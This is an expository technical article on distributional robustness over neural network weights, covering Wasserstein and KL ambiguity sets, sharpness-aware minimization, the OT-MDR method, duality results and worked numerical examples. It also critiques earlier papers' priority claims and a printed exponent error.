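# Distributional Robustness over Neural Network Weights

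## From worst-case data to worst-case weights

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each possible label. What it computes depends on its weights, the trainable numbers inside it (parameters is another word for the same thing). The symbol θ stands for all of them at once, so one value of θ is one complete network. Training means searching for a θ with a low training loss, the average penalty over N training examples:

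$$L_S(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

Here f_θ(x_n) is the network's output for the nth input, y_n is the correct label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows the more the two disagree. Since the examples stay fixed, the loss depends only on θ. It is like hilly ground where each point is a different network and the height is that network's loss. Ordinary training takes small steps downhill.

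But a low training loss does not guarantee a low loss on new examples, which are what the network's users care about. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, point out that the training loss of a modern network has many minima, and that minima with similar training loss can perform very differently on new data. Training loss alone is therefore not enough to choose among them. Distributional robustness over weights adds a second criterion, that the loss should stay low even when an adversary replaces the trained network, or a trained probability distribution over networks, with the nearby one that raises the loss most. In an older, related approach, the adversary changes the data instead.

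### An adversary that moves the data

A min-max problem is a game with two moves. The learner picks something, say a θ, and the adversary sees the pick and responds with whatever raises the loss most. The learner therefore picks the θ whose worst-case loss is smallest. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (Watson and Holmes, 2014) traces this rule in statistics to Abraham Wald, who in 1950 treated a decision as a zero-sum game against a malevolent Nature. The paper also gives the main objection to the rule, which is that with no limit on Nature, it is extremely pessimistic and ignores all evidence about what is likely. Later authors therefore restricted the adversary to an ambiguity set, typically a ball of radius ρ around a distribution that the learner has some reason to believe in.

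Distributionally robust optimisation over data applies this to the source of the examples. Let P₀ be the distribution that generates them. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, let the adversary replace P₀ with any distribution P in a ball around it:

$$\min_\theta \; \sup_{P:\, W_c(P, P_0) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim P}\big[\ell(\theta; Z)\big]$$

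Z is a random example, W_c is the Wasserstein distance (explained below), and "sup" is the highest value that the adversary can reach or approach. The budget ρ applies to the data as a whole, whereas a more familiar kind of adversary may change every image by up to the same fixed amount. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) stresses that a distributional adversary has no such uniform bound. It could leave nine images in ten unchanged and use the whole budget on the tenth.

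For deep networks this problem is intractable at an arbitrary radius, so Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard limit on the adversary with a penalty weighted by γ. For each training example z₀, their algorithm looks for an altered example z that maximises ℓ(θ; z) − γc(z, z₀), where c measures how far z is from z₀. It then takes an ordinary training step on the altered example. If the loss is smooth in the input and γ is large enough, the quantity to maximise has a single peak, and a few steps of gradient ascent get close to it. A large γ also keeps the alterations small, so the method guarantees only small to moderate robustness. It also provides a certificate, which is a computable upper bound on the worst-case loss. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. The smoothness condition is restrictive, because finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from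 ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

Sinha and colleagues have in mind applications such as detecting tumours in scans. Suppose a hospital trains a detector on its own scans, and a second hospital, whose scanner produces slightly darker pictures, installs it. The data differ between the hospitals even though the weights are the same. Data-space robustness protects against this shift, provided the second hospital's scans lie inside the ball.

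### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one into the other. Suppose a toy network has one weight, distribution A puts half its probability on 0 and half on 2, and distribution B puts half on 1 and half on 5. Moving the mass at 0 to 1 and the mass at 2 to 5 gives an average move of ½·1 + ½·3 = 2. Moving the mass at 0 to 5 and the mass at 2 to 1 gives an average of 3. Mixtures of these two plans have averages between 2 and 3, so the distance is 2.

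That is the distance of order 1. In general, for order p,

$$W_p(A,B) = \Big(\inf_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim M}\,\|u-v\|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where M runs over all transport plans from A to B. A higher order makes long moves count for more. In the example the order-2 distance is √(½·1 + ½·9) ≈ 2.24, and at order infinity only the longest move matters, which gives 3. A ball of radius ρ at order infinity therefore forbids any mass from travelling further than ρ.

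KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares probabilities at the same spot and has no notion of distance between spots:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\log\frac{P(\theta)}{Q(\theta)}$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. For a fair coin against one that lands heads 90% of the time it comes to 0.51. The other way round it is 0.37, so the order of the two arguments matters. It is infinite whenever P puts mass where Q has none. If B above had sat at 0.001 and 2.001, almost on top of A, its Wasserstein distance from A would have been 0.001 and its KL divergence from A still infinite.

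Sinha and colleagues chose the Wasserstein ball for this reason, since it contains distributions over examples outside the training set. The difference is starker for weights, because an adversary inside a KL ball can only shift probability among networks that the centre distribution already contains. If that distribution is a point mass on one network, the adversary cannot change it.

### An adversary that moves the weights

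The adversary can instead act on the weights θ while the training data stay fixed. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023) use this setup in *Optimal Transport Model Distributional Robustness* and call their method OT-MDR. The learner trains a centre distribution Q over weights. The adversary chooses the adversarial distribution, which is the one within Wasserstein distance ρ of Q that has the highest expected training loss, and the learner then adjusts Q to reduce that loss. Both therefore act on the weights, whereas in the data version the learner controls θ and the adversary controls the examples. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) gives this as the reason min-max training is less straightforward for weight changes than for input changes.

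For example, when a developer rounds a network's weights from 32 bits to 8 so that it fits on a phone, every weight shifts a little but the inputs stay the same. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Nonlinear ICA through Low-Complexity Autoencoders*, describe regions of weight space where such shifts barely affect the output, so a few bits per weight are enough. A network that still performs well after rounding may not perform well on the darker scans, and vice versa.

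Most authors in this field are not after safe rounding, however. They want better results on new data, and it is fair to ask why an adversary who never touches the data should help with that. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *GA-SAM*, offer a direct answer. Let θ be the best weights for the training data and θ* the best weights for the test data, and call the gap between them δ = θ* − θ. If the two datasets differ only slightly, their loss landscapes have nearly the same shape close to the minimum, and one is roughly a shifted copy of the other:

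$$L(w;\, \text{test}) \approx L(w - \delta;\, \text{train}) + \text{constant}$$

A small shift in the data acts like a small shift δ in the weights. Since δ is unknown at training time, the cautious approach is to keep the training loss low for every weight shift up to some size. Zhang and colleagues show that where the loss curves upward at a rate of at least μ, the length of δ is at most about 1/μ times the square root of the divergence between the datasets, times a factor that depends on the gradients. In 100 simulated trials, they mixed varying proportions of test data into the training data, and the length of δ grew roughly in line with the proportion.

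This is a good reason to expect some benefit, but only when the shift is small and the weights are already near a minimum. The tumour detector in a very different hospital may satisfy neither condition.

The centre distribution Q can take three forms, and Nguyen and colleagues give a training procedure for each:

- One network. Q is a point mass on a single θ. The adversary can still answer with a whole cloud of nearby networks.
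- An ensemble, meaning several separately parameterised networks whose predicted probabilities the user averages. Q gives each of the M members probability 1/M.
- A Bayesian posterior. One starts with a prior, a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, and multiplies it by how probable each θ makes the observed labels. After rescaling to sum to one, the result is the posterior. For a large network nobody can compute it exactly, so Nguyen and colleagues use a Gaussian approximation with a mean and a variance for each weight. To predict, one samples several networks from it and averages.

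Averaging changes the probabilities that a classifier reports as well as the label it ranks first, so experiments in this area rarely stop at accuracy, the share of test examples on which the top-ranked label is correct. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A p of 0.9 costs 0.11 and a p of 0.01 costs 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the score. The Brier score sums the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth, coded as 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. With two labels and a 90/10 prediction, that is 0.02 if the favoured label is right and 1.62 if it is wrong. (Some authors divide by the number of labels, so Brier scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

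Expected calibration error (ECE) measures only how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A group with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy has a gap of 0.10. Lower is better for NLL, Brier and ECE. ECE should never be used alone, because a model that ignores its input and always reports how common each label is can score almost perfectly.

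### Flat minima, SAM and the claim to be first

Researchers were looking for networks that tolerate changes to their weights well before anyone framed the search as a game. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1994) published an algorithm for finding such networks in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, and *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) credits them as the first to look for flat minima explicitly with a form of gradient descent. In the longer journal version, *Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays approximately constant. They prefer flat minima because the weights in a flat region can be specified coarsely, with few bits, and a network with such a short description is simple and should overfit less. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter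 Estimation* (2026), they thought flatness alone was insufficient and also wanted the minimum to be equally flat for every weight.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) argues that flatness is not well defined and means slightly different things in different works. Part of the problem is that flatness can change even when the network's function does not. If one multiplies the weights of one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and divides those of the next by 10, the network computes the same function, but the second layer becomes ten times as sensitive to a change of a given size. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) shows that a flat minimum can do poorly on new data even in convex problems, which are much simpler than neural networks.

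Foret and colleagues turned flatness into a min-max problem in 2020. Their method, sharpness-aware minimization or SAM, trains a network on the highest loss within a small ball around its weights. Sharpness is then the rise from the loss at the centre to that highest loss:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} L_S(\theta + \epsilon) \;-\; L_S(\theta)$$

SAM's adversary moves one network to one other network, but several papers soon connected SAM with distributions over weights. In *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, Möllenhoff and Khan (2022) derived SAM from the Bayesian objective by replacing its expected loss with a maximum loss. In their reading, SAM finds the mean of a Gaussian posterior with fixed variance. *Rethinking Sharpness-Aware Minimization as Variational Inference* (2022) put worst-case and random Gaussian perturbations of the weights in a single framework and added a variant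 that learns the perturbation size for each weight. A few months before OT-MDR, *Flat Seeking Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defined sharpness for a whole distribution over networks and derived the posterior that accounts for it.

Taken literally, two claims by Nguyen and colleagues are incorrect. They say that theirs is, "to the best of our knowledge", the first work to consider distributional robustness in model space, and that nobody had explored the connection between SAM and distributional robustness. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues had already derived the SAM objective from the usual assumption of distributionally robust optimisation, that the divergence between training and test data is bounded. *Robust Generalization against Photon-Limited Corruptions via Worst-Case Sharpness Minimization* (2023) also combines the two ideas, by minimising sharpness on a worst-case distribution of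 the data.

The broader claim conflicts with Watson and Holmes, whose abstract describes perturbing a model "within a neighbourhood of model space". They take a posterior over a model's parameters, draw a KL ball around it and let the adversary choose the distribution in the ball with the highest expected loss. The adversary does this by multiplying the posterior density at each θ by exp(λ·loss) and rescaling, where λ grows with the radius. If two sampled values of θ start with equal weight and have losses of 1 and 2, then λ = 1 changes their weights from 50/50 to about 27/73. This is called exponential tilting, and OT-MDR uses a version of it confined to a small ball. Watson and Holmes credit the economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who used KL balls of this kind for macroeconomic models around 2001. More recently, *Decision-Theoretic Robustness for Network Models* (2026) applies the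 same tilting to samples from a posterior.

The older work has a different purpose. Watson and Holmes want to know whether a decision would hold up if the model were imperfect, and they do not train neural networks. One of their examples uses a model with 28 parameters to evaluate public funding for a vaccine. Their adversary also has less effect as the posterior narrows. They show that, for small λ, the expected loss rises at a rate equal to the variance of the loss under the posterior, which is zero for a point mass. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, similarly show that sensitivity to worst-case changes of the posterior vanishes as the posterior's variance shrinks to zero.

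A Wasserstein adversary remains effective in that case because it can move probability mass to networks that the centre distribution did not contain. This leaves Nguyen and colleagues with a narrower, more defensible claim than the one they make: unlike these earlier works, they put a Wasserstein ball around a distribution over neural-network weights and train the distribution against it.

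## Choosing which weight distributions the adversary may use

A developer who wants to train this way first has to decide how far the adversary may go. For OT-MDR that means choosing a radius ρ and an order p. The training problem is then

$$\min_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\;\sup_{\tilde Q:\;W_p(\tilde Q,\,Q)\,\le\,\rho}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\theta\sim\tilde Q}\big[L_S(\tilde\theta)\big]$$

Here 𝒬 is the family of distributions the learner may choose from, such as all point masses or all Gaussians. The adversary replaces Q with the distribution Q̃.

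The adversary's half of the problem looks hopeless, because Q̃ may be any distribution at all over millions of weights. It gets easier if one keeps track of where each network goes. A transport plan M is a distribution over pairs (θ, θ̃), in which θ comes from Q and θ̃ is the network that replaces it. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an adversary who chooses the plan can reach exactly the same loss as one who chooses Q̃ directly. The Wasserstein limit then becomes a budget for average movement:

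$$\mathbb{E}_{(\theta,\tilde\theta)\sim M}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^p\;\le\;\rho^p$$

Some networks can move a long way if others stay put.

### Replacing the budget with a price

The budget ties all the moves together, since a longer move for one network leaves less for the rest. A price removes the tie. Suppose the adversary pays λ for each unit of movement, measured as ‖θ̃ − θ‖^p. Any plan within the budget leaves ρ^p minus its average movement unspent. That amount is never negative, so adding λ times it cannot lower the total:

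$$\mathbb{E}_M[L_S(\tilde\theta)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_M[L_S(\tilde\theta)]+\lambda\big(\rho^p-\mathbb{E}_M\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^p\big)\;=\;\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_M\big[L_S(\tilde\theta)-\lambda\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^p\big]$$

In the last expression, nothing connects the move of one network to the move of another. The adversary can therefore look for the best replacement for each θ separately. Call the result

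$$\varphi_\lambda(\theta)=\sup_{\tilde\theta}\big\{L_S(\tilde\theta)-\lambda\|\tilde\theta-\theta\|^p\big\}$$

No plan within the budget can then produce an expected loss above λρ^p + E_Q[φ_λ(θ)]. This holds for every λ ≥ 0, so the lowest of these bounds is the most informative. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, prove that the lowest bound is exact:

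$$\sup_{\tilde Q:\,W_p(\tilde Q,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_{\tilde Q}[L_S]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\varphi_\lambda(\theta)\big]\Big\}$$

The right-hand side is the dual. The proof assumes that the loss has a finite average under Q and is upper semicontinuous, which means that it takes the higher value at any jump.

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a shorter argument that there is no duality gap. Let V(b) be the adversary's highest loss with a budget of b = ρ^p. An equal mixture of two plans uses the average of their budgets and produces the average of their losses. V is therefore concave, so each extra unit of budget adds no more loss than the unit before. Because V is concave, V(b) is the lowest height at b among the straight lines that lie above V. A line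 of slope λ lies above V only if its intercept is at least sup_b{V(b) − λb}. This intercept equals E_Q[φ_λ(θ)], the adversary's best result after subtracting λ per unit of budget used. Minimising λb + E_Q[φ_λ(θ)] over λ therefore gives V(b).

This argument works for losses with any kind of jump, given a technical condition that allows the separate maximisations. It covers only positive radii. If the loss is 0 at θ = 0 and 1 everywhere else, and the centre is a point mass at 0, the worst loss is 0 at radius zero and 1 at every positive radius.

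The best λ also describes how the adversary behaves. Blanchet and Murthy show that when λ is positive, a worst-case plan, if one exists, uses the whole budget. The plan then sends each θ to a network θ̃ that maximises L_S(θ̃) − λ‖θ̃ − θ‖^p. When λ = 0, the budget is large enough for the adversary to send every network to one with the highest possible loss.

The dual reduces a search over distributions to a search over one number, the multiplier on the radius constraint, and a separate maximization for each sampled network. In the data version, Sinha and colleagues fix this multiplier in advance as the penalty weight γ, so the developer gives up control of the radius.

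The dual printed in the OT-MDR paper has an exponent error that matters to anyone implementing it. The paper defines the ball with a p-th root, as above, so the dual should contain λρ^p, but the printed term is λρ. With p = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the printed formula describes a ball of radius √0.1, or about 0.32. The two versions agree at p = 1. The error does not affect the paper's experiments, because the training procedure is derived from the p = ∞ case and does not use the dual.

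### What the order changes

Consider a network with one weight, θ. Its loss is 0 when |θ| < 1 and 10 otherwise. The centre distribution is a point mass at 0, and the radius is 0.1. To raise the expected loss, the adversary has to move some probability mass a distance of at least 1.

| Order p | Cost of moving all the mass to the cliff | Budget ρ^p | Share the adversary can move | Worst expected loss |
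|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.1 |
| ∞ | forbidden | no move above 0.1 | 0% | 0 |

The dual gives the same numbers. At order 2, the adversary can stay at 0 and gain nothing, or move to the cliff and gain 10 − λ, so φ_λ(0) is the larger of 0 and 10 − λ. The dual minimises 0.01λ + max(0, 10 − λ), which falls until λ reaches 10 and then rises, so its minimum is 0.1. At λ = 10, the penalty for moving to the cliff equals the gain of 10, so the adversary is indifferent between moving and staying. It can therefore split the point mass, moving 1% and leaving 99% at 0. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) builds worst-case distributions in the same way, as a mixture of two transport maps.

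For a fixed radius ρ, raising the order p never enlarges the ball, so the worst loss never increases. In this example, the worst loss equals 10ρ^p for any radius up to 1 and any finite order. At order infinity, it stays at 0 until ρ reaches 1, then jumps to 10. Training at order infinity is therefore unaffected by a cliff just beyond the radius, whereas cliffs at any distance have some effect on training at order 1.

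With several networks, the order also determines how the adversary divides the perturbation among them. Let the loss at θ be the lower of ½θ² and 4.5(θ − 1)². It has minima at 0, with curvature 1, and at 1, with curvature 9. The centre distribution puts half its probability on each minimum, and ρ is again 0.1.

At order infinity, the adversary may move each network independently by up to 0.1. The loss rises to ½ · 0.01 = 0.005 for the flat network and 4.5 · 0.01 = 0.045 for the sharp one, for an average of 0.025. At order 2, the limit is instead on the squared movement averaged over the two networks, which may be at most 0.01. Each unit of this average raises the expected loss by 0.5 if it comes from moving the flat network and by 4.5 if it comes from moving the sharp one. The adversary therefore moves only the sharp network, by √0.02, or about 0.14, for an expected loss of ½ · 4.5 · 0.02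 = 0.045.

The gap between 0.025 and 0.045 is an instance of a general inequality. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) proves that the worst case over one shared ball is at least the weighted average of the worst cases around each network separately. The result holds for finite orders and a class of losses that includes this one.

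Training an ensemble against an order-2 adversary therefore penalizes sharpness only in the sharpest member, and that member's share of the probability hardly matters. If its share were 10% instead of 50%, the adversary would move it by 0.1/√0.1, or about 0.32, and the expected loss would still be 0.045. An order-infinity adversary raises the loss of every member, so training against it penalizes sharpness in all of them.

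A more serious drawback of a finite order is that the worst-case expected loss can be infinite. In the landscape with two minima, an order-1 adversary can move a share m of the probability a distance of 0.1/m, so the average distance moved (the transport cost) is exactly 0.1. Far from the minima the loss grows with the square of the distance, so this share adds about m · ½ · (0.1/m)² = 0.005/m to the expected loss, which grows without limit as m shrinks. Blanchet and Murthy give the general rule that the worst case is infinite whenever the loss grows faster than the transport cost.

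Deep networks can easily meet that condition. In a plain ReLU network with k layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the outputs by s^k. If the network misclassifies even one training example, its negative log-likelihood on that example also grows like s^k. The adversary can always find such a network. For a plain ten-layer network, every order below 10 therefore gives an infinite worst case for every Q, so the objective cannot be used to choose between them. Normalisation layers weaken this effect, and a hard limit on the size of the weights removes it. Order infinity avoids it because no mass can leave the small ball around each network, which makes it the natural choice for weights. The training procedures of Nguyen and colleagues are also based on order infinity, which leads to SAM when there is a single network.

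### KL balls and exponential tilting

Since a KL adversary cannot change a point mass, it needs a reference distribution that already has some spread. One option is to start from a network θ and add a random perturbation ε from a distribution μ, for instance the uniform distribution over a ball of radius ρ. The adversary may replace μ with any other distribution P, but it pays 1/t for each unit of KL divergence between P and μ. Its best result is then

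$$\sup_{P}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim P}[L_S(\theta+\epsilon)]-\tfrac1t\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\mu)\Big\}\;=\;\tfrac1t\log\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mu}\big[e^{\,tL_S(\theta+\epsilon)}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the exponentially tilted loss. The derivation starts from the tilted version of the reference distribution:

$$P_t(\epsilon)=\frac{\mu(\epsilon)\,e^{\,tL_S(\theta+\epsilon)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mu}\big[e^{\,tL_S(\theta+\epsilon)}\big]$$

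Now compare an arbitrary P with this tilted distribution. Since log P_t(ε) = log μ(ε) + tL_S(θ + ε) − log Z,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_t)=\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\mu)-t\,\mathbb{E}_P[L_S(\theta+\epsilon)]+\log Z$$

Dividing by t and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_P[L_S(\theta+\epsilon)]-\tfrac1t\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\mu)=\tfrac1t\log Z-\tfrac1t\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_t)$$

The adversary chooses P to maximise the left-hand side. Only the last term on the right depends on P. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the maximum is (1/t) log Z, reached at P = P_t. The derivation requires Z to be finite.

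In the earlier example of two equally weighted networks with losses of 1 and 2, tilting at t = 1 raises the expected loss from 1.5 to 1.73. Subtracting the adversary's penalty, a KL divergence of 0.11, gives a tilted loss of 1.62, which matches log((e¹ + e²)/2). At t = 10, the tilted loss is 1.93.

Li, Zhou and Bilmes (2025) train networks on this quantity in *Tilted Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They show that the quantity approaches the average loss over μ as t goes to 0 and, when the reference is a ball, the maximum that SAM uses as t goes to infinity. For small t, it is approximately the average plus t/2 times the variance of the loss. The variance in the example is 0.25, so at t = 0.1 the approximation gives 1.5125, which matches the exact value to four decimal places.

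A fixed limit r on the KL divergence gives the same distribution. By the penalty argument, the worst expected loss is the minimum over t of r/t plus the tilted loss, so the limit only determines which t applies. The result appears across fields. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a paper about how people choose when information takes effort to acquire, calls it the familiar representation of the worst-case prior.

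KL divergence takes no account of distance, so the reference distribution largely determines which weight perturbations the adversary can use. In the earlier example with a cliff at |θ| = 1, a uniform reference on the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 gives a tilted loss of 0 at every t, because no perturbation reaches the cliff. With a Gaussian reference of standard deviation 0.1, a perturbation reaches the cliff with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The tilted loss is then about 0.015 at t = 5 but 4.7 at t = 10. A developer who picked t by trial and error could easily miss how sharply the loss rises.

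Gaussian references have a further weakness, which shows up at an ordinary minimum. For a loss of ½hε² and a standard deviation of σ, the tilted loss is

$$-\frac{1}{2t}\log\big(1-t\,h\,\sigma^2\big)\qquad\text{if } t\,h\,\sigma^2<1$$

and infinite otherwise. With σ = 0.1 and t = 10, a minimum of curvature 1 has a tilted loss of 0.0053, barely above its average of 0.005. A minimum of curvature 9 has a tilted loss of 0.115 against an average of 0.045, and from t ≈ 11.1 onwards its tilted loss is infinite. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of $\mathcal{H}_2$ Synthesis* (2026) derives the many-dimensional version for a problem in control engineering, with the logarithm of a determinant in place of log(1 − thσ²). The worst-case distribution there is again a Gaussian with mean zero, but with a different covariance. In the one-weight example at curvature 9, tilting widens the variance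 from 0.01 to 0.1.

A Gaussian reference gives an infinite tilted loss at every positive t if the loss grows faster than the square of the distance from the Gaussian's center, as it does in a plain ReLU network with three or more layers. Restricting the reference to a ball avoids this, and Li and colleagues do so in all their experiments.

OT-MDR combines a hard ball with tilting. At order infinity, Nguyen and colleagues add a term that rewards the adversary for a plan with high entropy, meaning one that spreads its probability widely. The entropy of a distribution on a ball equals a constant minus its KL divergence from the uniform distribution on that ball. For each θ, the adversary therefore faces the same problem as above with a uniform reference, and its best answer is a density proportional to exp(tL_S(θ̃)) inside the ball of radius ρ around θ. (They write λ for t, which has nothing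 to do with the price λ in the dual.)

They then state the learner's task as minimising the expected loss under this tilted distribution, which would be 1.73 in the example with losses of 1 and 2. Their update for a single network instead averages the gradients at the adversary's sampled networks. According to Li and colleagues, an average of gradients with tilted weights is the gradient of the tilted loss, which is 1.62 in the example. The gradient of the expected loss would need an extra term, because the tilted probabilities also change with θ. With exact samples, the procedure would thus minimise the tilted loss rather than the objective in the paper. The difference is harmless, since it disappears as t grows.

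### Why a single network always does at least as well

Under the Wasserstein objective, every distribution Q has a worst-case loss at least as high as that of some point mass, that is, a single network. Spreading probability across networks therefore offers no robustness advantage over training one, although robustness is an obvious reason to train a distribution.

The proof takes a few lines. Write R(Q) for the worst-case loss of Q, and let λ* be the price that attains the minimum in the dual for Q. Blanchet and Murthy show that such a price exists. Then

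$$R(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\lambda^*\rho^p+\varphi_{\lambda^*}(\theta)\big]$$

An average cannot lie below every one of the values that go into it. There is therefore some network θ₀ with λ*ρ^p + φ_{λ*}(θ₀) ≤ R(Q). Now let the learner use θ₀ alone. The dual for a point mass at θ₀ is the minimum of λρ^p + φ_λ(θ₀) over all prices, and λ* is one of the prices it may use. So

$$R(\delta_{\theta_0})=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\big\{\lambda\rho^p+\varphi_\lambda(\theta_0)\big\}\;\le\;\lambda^*\rho^p+\varphi_{\lambda^*}(\theta_0)\;\le\;R(Q)$$

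where δ_{θ₀} is the point mass at θ₀. At order infinity the argument is shorter still, because R(Q) is simply the average, over networks drawn from Q, of the highest loss in the ball around each one. At least one of those highest losses is no greater than the average. The same holds if the tilted loss replaces the highest loss.

In the landscape with two minima, an even mixture of the sharp and flat networks has a worst-case loss of 0.045 at order 2 and 0.025 at order infinity. The flat network alone has a worst-case loss of 0.005 at both orders. Mixing in the sharp network raises the loss because it gives the adversary a better target.

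If the adversary is restricted to a KL ball around Q itself and the learner is free to choose Q, the learner can put all the probability on the network with the lowest training loss. The adversary then has nothing to reweight, and the problem reduces to ordinary training. Watson and Holmes avoid this because they centre the ball on a posterior, which they do not choose.

Ensembles and Bayesian networks can still be useful, but the case for them has to come from outside the min-max objective. One source is a penalty for moving far from a spread-out prior, which discourages point masses. The objective of Nguyen and colleagues has no such penalty, so nothing in it stops the variance of a Gaussian Q from shrinking towards zero. Another source is the choice of 𝒬, which rules out point masses if it contains only Gaussians of a fixed variance or only ensembles whose members must differ. The developer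 has then chosen the spread in advance, and training provides no evidence that the choice was good.

Pham, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Ensemble Diversity with Interactive Bayesian Distributional Robustness for Fine-tuning Foundation Models*, use the same kind of dual around a posterior, but add a diversity term to the loss and a KL term that ties the posterior to a prior. They add the diversity term because networks sampled independently from a posterior can all collapse into a single mode (one region of high probability).

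The most natural argument for an ensemble is that its users average predictions, whereas the objective averages losses. Suppose an ensemble has two networks and there are two training examples. The first network gives the correct labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.3 and 0.9. Each has an average loss of (0.105 + 1.204)/2 = 0.65, so the objective for the pair is also 0.65. A user who averages the networks' probabilities gets 0.6 on both examples, for a loss of 0.51, but the objective doesn't count this improvement.

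An objective that scored the averaged prediction would capture this benefit, but the proof above would no longer apply. The proof requires the expected loss to be a plain average over networks, which the loss of an averaged prediction is not. The dual would fail for the same reason, so a developer who wants the benefit in the objective has to give up maximising separately for each network.

### An adversary that moves before the draw

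The transport plan also lets the adversary respond separately to each network the learner might draw from Q, so randomizing does little to protect the learner.

Suppose instead that the adversary must commit to one shift ε before the draw, and that the same shift applies to whichever network comes up. The problem becomes

$$\min_Q\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[L_S(\theta+\epsilon)\big]$$

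Spread can help when the adversary must shift every network by the same amount. In the earlier example, the loss is 0 for |θ| below 1 and 10 from there on. With a radius of 1.5, the adversary can move any single θ to a loss of 10, because the safe region is only 2 wide. A learner who tosses a fair coin between θ = −0.9 and θ = 0.9 does better, with an expected loss of at most 5. A shift to the right can push the network at 0.9 out of the safe region, but it moves the one at −0.9 no further than 0.6. A shift to the left does the reverse. The original adversary, which can push each network in its own direction, can raise the same mixture's loss to 10.

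The learner cannot do better than the coin toss. If the adversary shifts the weights by +1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, the two resulting networks are 3 apart and cannot both lie in the safe region, so the expected loss is at least 5 for every θ. Here the value is 5 whichever side commits first, provided both may randomise. If the adversary had to announce a single shift of +1.5, the learner would pick θ = −0.9 and have a loss of 0.

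Results of this kind, in which the order of the moves makes no difference, come from minimax theorems. The minimum and maximum in the original objective cannot be swapped directly, because the adversary chooses from a ball around Q, and that ball is undefined until the learner has picked Q. At order infinity, one can fix this by letting the adversary choose a function that assigns a reply to every possible θ. The swap is then valid but yields nothing new, since the best function assigns each θ the worst network in its ball, and the learner's best answer is again a single θ.

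Even when the adversary's set does not depend on Q, the standard theorems have conditions that can fail. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, warns that many studies overlook the conditions of the best-known one, Sion's theorem. In the form these studies need, the theorem requires the adversary's set to be weakly compact, so a sequence of distributions in the set cannot converge to a limit outside it. It also requires the expected loss to be upper semicontinuous in the distribution. Many popular ambiguity sets are not weakly compact, and upper semicontinuity fails for unbounded losses, including every non-trivial convex loss on an unbounded space.

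There may also be no worst-case distribution, which is why the objective at the start of this section has "sup" where Nguyen and colleagues write "max". *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) gives an example with a ball around a point mass at 0, in which distributions on two points get ever closer to the upper limit on expected loss but none reaches it. For instance, with order 1, ρ = 0.1 and a loss of max(0, θ − 1), moving a share 1/r of the probability to θ = 0.1r puts the distribution on the edge of the ball and gives an expected loss of 0.1 − 1/r. As r grows, the adversary moves less mass further away, and the expected loss approaches 0.1 without reaching it. At order infinity, this cannot happen with a continuous loss, because a continuous function reaches its maximum on a closed ball of finite radius.

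## Training one network against its worst nearby weights

When the learner trains a single network, Q is a point mass at θ. At a finite order, the adversary could still send a small share of the probability far away. Nguyen and colleagues rule this out by changing the cost of a move. A move of length up to ρ costs its length, and any longer move costs infinity. No affordable move then costs more than ρ, so the average always stays within the budget, and the adversary may use any distribution on the ball of radius ρ around θ. As at order infinity, the worst case is then the highest loss in the ball, and the problem becomes

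$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L_S(\theta+\epsilon)$$

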